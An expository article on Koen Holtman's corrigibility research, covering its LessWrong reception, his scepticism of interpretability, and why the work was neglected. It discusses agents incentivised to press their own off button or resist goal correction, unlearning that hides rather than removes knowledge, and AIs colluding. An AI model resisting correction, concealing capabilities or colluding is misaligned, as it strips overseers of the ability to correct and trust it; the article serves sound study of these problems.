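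## How the work reached other researchers

Holtman had no laboratory or university to circulate his research, so it reached readers through preprints, one academic conference, forum posts, talks and the 2023 Data Skeptic episode. The papers were posted on arXiv, a website where researchers share work without waiting for peer review.

One paper did go through peer review. *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), an eleven-page paper on the input terminal, appeared in the proceedings of AGI-20, a conference on artificial general intelligence. In it, Holtman thanks Stuart Armstrong, Ryan Carey, Tom Everitt and David Krueger for feedback on drafts. Armstrong had devised the method behind the balancing term, and Everitt had published mathematical work on agents that can modify their own goals. So within a year of the first results, some of the people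 best placed to check the mathematics had seen at least part of it.

### Nine posts on LessWrong

The public reaction is easiest to follow on LessWrong, where Holtman published nine posts about the research between August 2019 and December 2021. Holtman's profile showed these scores in June 2025:

| Date | Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | New paper: Corrigibility with Utility Preservation | 44 | 11 |
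| October 2019 | The Simulation Epiphany Problem | 15 | 13 |
| July 2020 | New paper: AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function | 21 | 2 |
| February 2021 | Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems | 10 | 0 |
| February 2021 | Creating AGI Safety Interlocks | 7 | 4 |
| February 2021 | Disentangling Corrigibility: 2015-2021 | 22 | 20 |
| February 2021 | Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals, and Machine Learning Agents | 6 | 2 |
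| February 2021 | Safely controlling the AGI agent reward function | 8 | 0 |
| December 2021 | Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures | 8 | 5 |

No later post got more than half as many points as the first. On the Alignment Forum, which scores posts separately, the five posts in the *Counterfactual Planning* series (Holtman, 2021) got between 3 and 9 points. A job notice for the AI Standards Lab that Holtman posted in December 2023 got 17 points, more than six of the nine research posts did.

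The nine posts add up to 141 points, but Holtman's karma, a running total for everything a user writes on the site, stood at 543. Most of his karma therefore probably came from comments on other people's posts.

A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, with more weight given to the votes of established users. The score roughly indicates how much the post interested the site's regulars, but it is a poor guide to whether the underlying paper is correct, since people can vote without opening the paper. Holtman has remarked that the posts with the most votes and comments are often the ones that policymakers and mainstream scientists would find strangest.

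### Neither a rationalist nor an effective altruist

Much of the audience on these forums comes from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, and effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Holtman wrote, "I am not an EA, but I am an alignment researcher." On LessWrong, Holtman wrote "I am not a rationalist" and reported reading the site only occasionally, mostly to find links to academic papers.

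Holtman's counterfactual planner is safer because the model it plans with is wrong about the off switch. Holtman calls this "the right kind of incorrect" and notes that it seems to go against principles that rationalists hold dear. Rationalists value accurate beliefs.

Holtman has come to think it is entirely wrong to assume that work on fairness or self-driving car safety has little to do with catastrophic risks from AI. People on the forums usually make this assumption and leave out researchers in these fields when they count alignment researchers. Technical researchers also tend to imagine an AI that serves either one user or all of humanity. Holtman has been moving into the cases in between, where people with different interests have to agree on rules for an AI. Holtman believes many researchers avoid this area because they find it less interesting technically and do not want to anger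 any of the parties.

### Reading a network or building a safe one

Holtman is also sceptical about interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, at least as a safety method for high-risk systems.

Holtman compares a neural network to a program written by an amateur who knows nothing about the subject and has tweaked the code until it passes every test. Such a program may be very hard to understand, and it may fail spectacularly on an input the tests left out. Holtman argues that computer scientists who work on provable safety long ago gave up trying to prove that existing "spaghetti code" is safe. The best way to get a program that people can understand is to write it with that aim from the start. Holtman finds reverse-engineering neural networks interesting as an intellectual quest, but sees "very limited potential" in it for the high-risk parts of a system.

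The counterfactual planner is an example of the alternative, safety by construction. Anyone who reads the design can see that the button does nothing in the model the agent plans with. Holtman prefers this to a separate proof because the notation usually shows how the design works. The approach also does not require every part of the agent to be readable. In a comment under *New paper*, Holtman noted that the 2019 safety layer can go around a complex and opaque utility function. But the planner still has to learn its model of the world, and a safe design does not make that model accurate.

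Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the idea that neural networks are tangled. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main function. Only about 2–4% remain unexplained.

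Cammarata also revisited an older image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

If Cammarata is right, the comparison with spaghetti code is too harsh. But the image model also gives Holtman some support, because changes in how people built the network accidentally made it readable. Engineers had introduced those changes to help networks learn.

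Reading a model's parts can reveal problems that tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined language models after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden it instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped show how. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, but they were less useful for spotting harmful text, where classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better.

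Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, hopes interpretability tools can show that a model is misaligned, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). This is close to Holtman's position on high-risk systems. But Nanda does not expect any current line of research, which would include safety by construction, to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

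Two leading teams have since given up full reverse-engineering as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned to problems it could work on directly and was using experiments to measure its progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

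Neither team concluded that it should stop looking inside networks. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss more problems. Anthropic also has to investigate cases where its models attacked real computer systems. Holtman's argument is about how to build a high-risk system, and it is little help to a company that needs to know why a neural network it already uses misbehaved.

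### Why few people took up the work

In a discussion about stopping AIs from colluding with one another, Holtman explained why researchers leave parts of AI safety almost untouched. Another commenter blamed a tacit belief that such collusion was inevitable, but Holtman thought the cause was more social. In Holtman's view, working where almost nobody else works is lonely, and most people instinctively avoid it. They also have a rational reason to avoid it, since a researcher who wants comments and citations does best to choose a problem that other people already work on.

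This fits corrigibility fairly well. Max Harms, who works on the subject, said in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that effectively nobody was working on it full-time. But a subject with few researchers can still interest readers. *CAST*, Harms's 2024 proposal to train an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, got 164 points on LessWrong, almost four times Holtman's best score. Interest in AI had grown enormously by then, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, a lack of colleagues can discourage people from starting work on corrigibility, but it doesn't explain why those who were already interested passed over Holtman's papers.

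Another possible reason is that the papers are hard to read. When people on LessWrong and Twitter began discussing "Holtman's neglected result", Holtman replied that the world was not entirely to blame for neglecting the 2019 paper, because it was full of dense mathematics. Holtman recommends starting with *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* and perhaps never reading the 2019 paper.

Holtman was more upset that people had neglected the two follow-up papers, which present the same results with more accessible mathematics. The posts announcing them got 21 and 10 points, against 44 for the first, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Readers also disagreed about whether the 2019 paper was hard to follow. One praised its writing as concrete and clear, while another complained of chasing definitions for tens of minutes to find a simple idea.

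The remaining explanation is that readers doubted the papers solved the real problem. One commenter spent an hour or two on the 2019 paper and concluded that it did not solve corrigibility, because the maintenance penalty would give the agent a reason to press its own button. Holtman replied that the simulations would have shown such an incentive.

Another commenter proposed a simpler test in which the agent must start by building one of two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, and the other switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. The commenter predicted that an agent with the balancing term would build the machine that the button doesn't affect.

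The point values in Holtman's car factory example support the prediction. Suppose the machine makes ten cars after the press. Ten petrol cars are worth 20 points under the normal goal and minus 20 under the new one, so the balancing term adds 40 and the agent ends up with 20. Ten electric cars are worth 10 points under either goal, so the term adds nothing and the agent ends up with 10. The commenter was less sure about Holtman's full design, which includes the maintenance penalty.

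A similar argument took place in late 2022 under the announcement of the AI Alignment Awards, a $100,000 research contest on corrigibility and one other alignment problem. Holtman was glad someone wanted to draw people to corrigibility, but found it strange to ask for 500-word essays that students would judge first. Holtman also thought some of the senior judges belonged to an insular group that believed only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and offered to join the panel for balance.

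In the same comment, Holtman called the technical problem of corrigibility "mostly solved by now, even for AGI". The remaining problem, in Holtman's view, was how policy could force companies to use the methods even when this cost them money. A reader objected that this was misleading because, while the 2019 paper might be a big deal as mathematics, people would still not know how to train a real AI to behave that way. Holtman replied that until an AGI exists, everyone can only speculate about how hard this will be. Holtman remained optimistic, partly from an expectation that regulators would ban some dangerous designs outright.

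Holtman has also pointed out that a critic can break any safety design by inventing an environment in which it fails, and so can always go on believing that the "real" problem is unsolved. But a researcher can also define a problem so narrowly that a proof solves it.

Doubt explains the neglect better than loneliness or difficulty does, but much of that doubt came before people had read the papers. Neither Yudkowsky nor Turner had read the whole 2019 paper when they criticised it in 2021. When Holtman asks people why they believe nobody can build a corrigible agent, they usually answer "because MIRI", meaning Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they have not read its technical papers either. Someone who already believes the problem is far from solved has little reason to work through 35 pages by an unfamiliar author who appears to have solved it.

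### Later work on corrigibility

Later researchers have given Holtman some attention. Harms's proposal links to the 2019 announcement, but Harms names Paul Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Turner as the main influences.

A draft paper criticised methods like the balancing term as poorly suited to changing an agent's goal repeatedly. Holtman came across the draft and commented that this limitation came from the mathematics in the 2015 paper, and that the 2020 paper on the input terminal had already overcome it.

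Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto wrote *Corrigibility Transformation*, the ICML paper that found no existing goals that were both corrigible and competitive. Hudson's method uses predictions of the reward an AI would get if it could prevent an update to its goal without giving anything up. This approach resembles Holtman's counterfactual planner.

Whether Holtman's designs are an exception to Hudson's claim depends on what "competitive" means. The 2019 agent loses little while its goal stays the same, but its bureaucratic blindness makes it do worse when the goal changes. Hudson also wants to stop an AI from resisting correction during training. The first commenter on Holtman's paper warned in 2019 that a safety layer added after training would come too late to do this.
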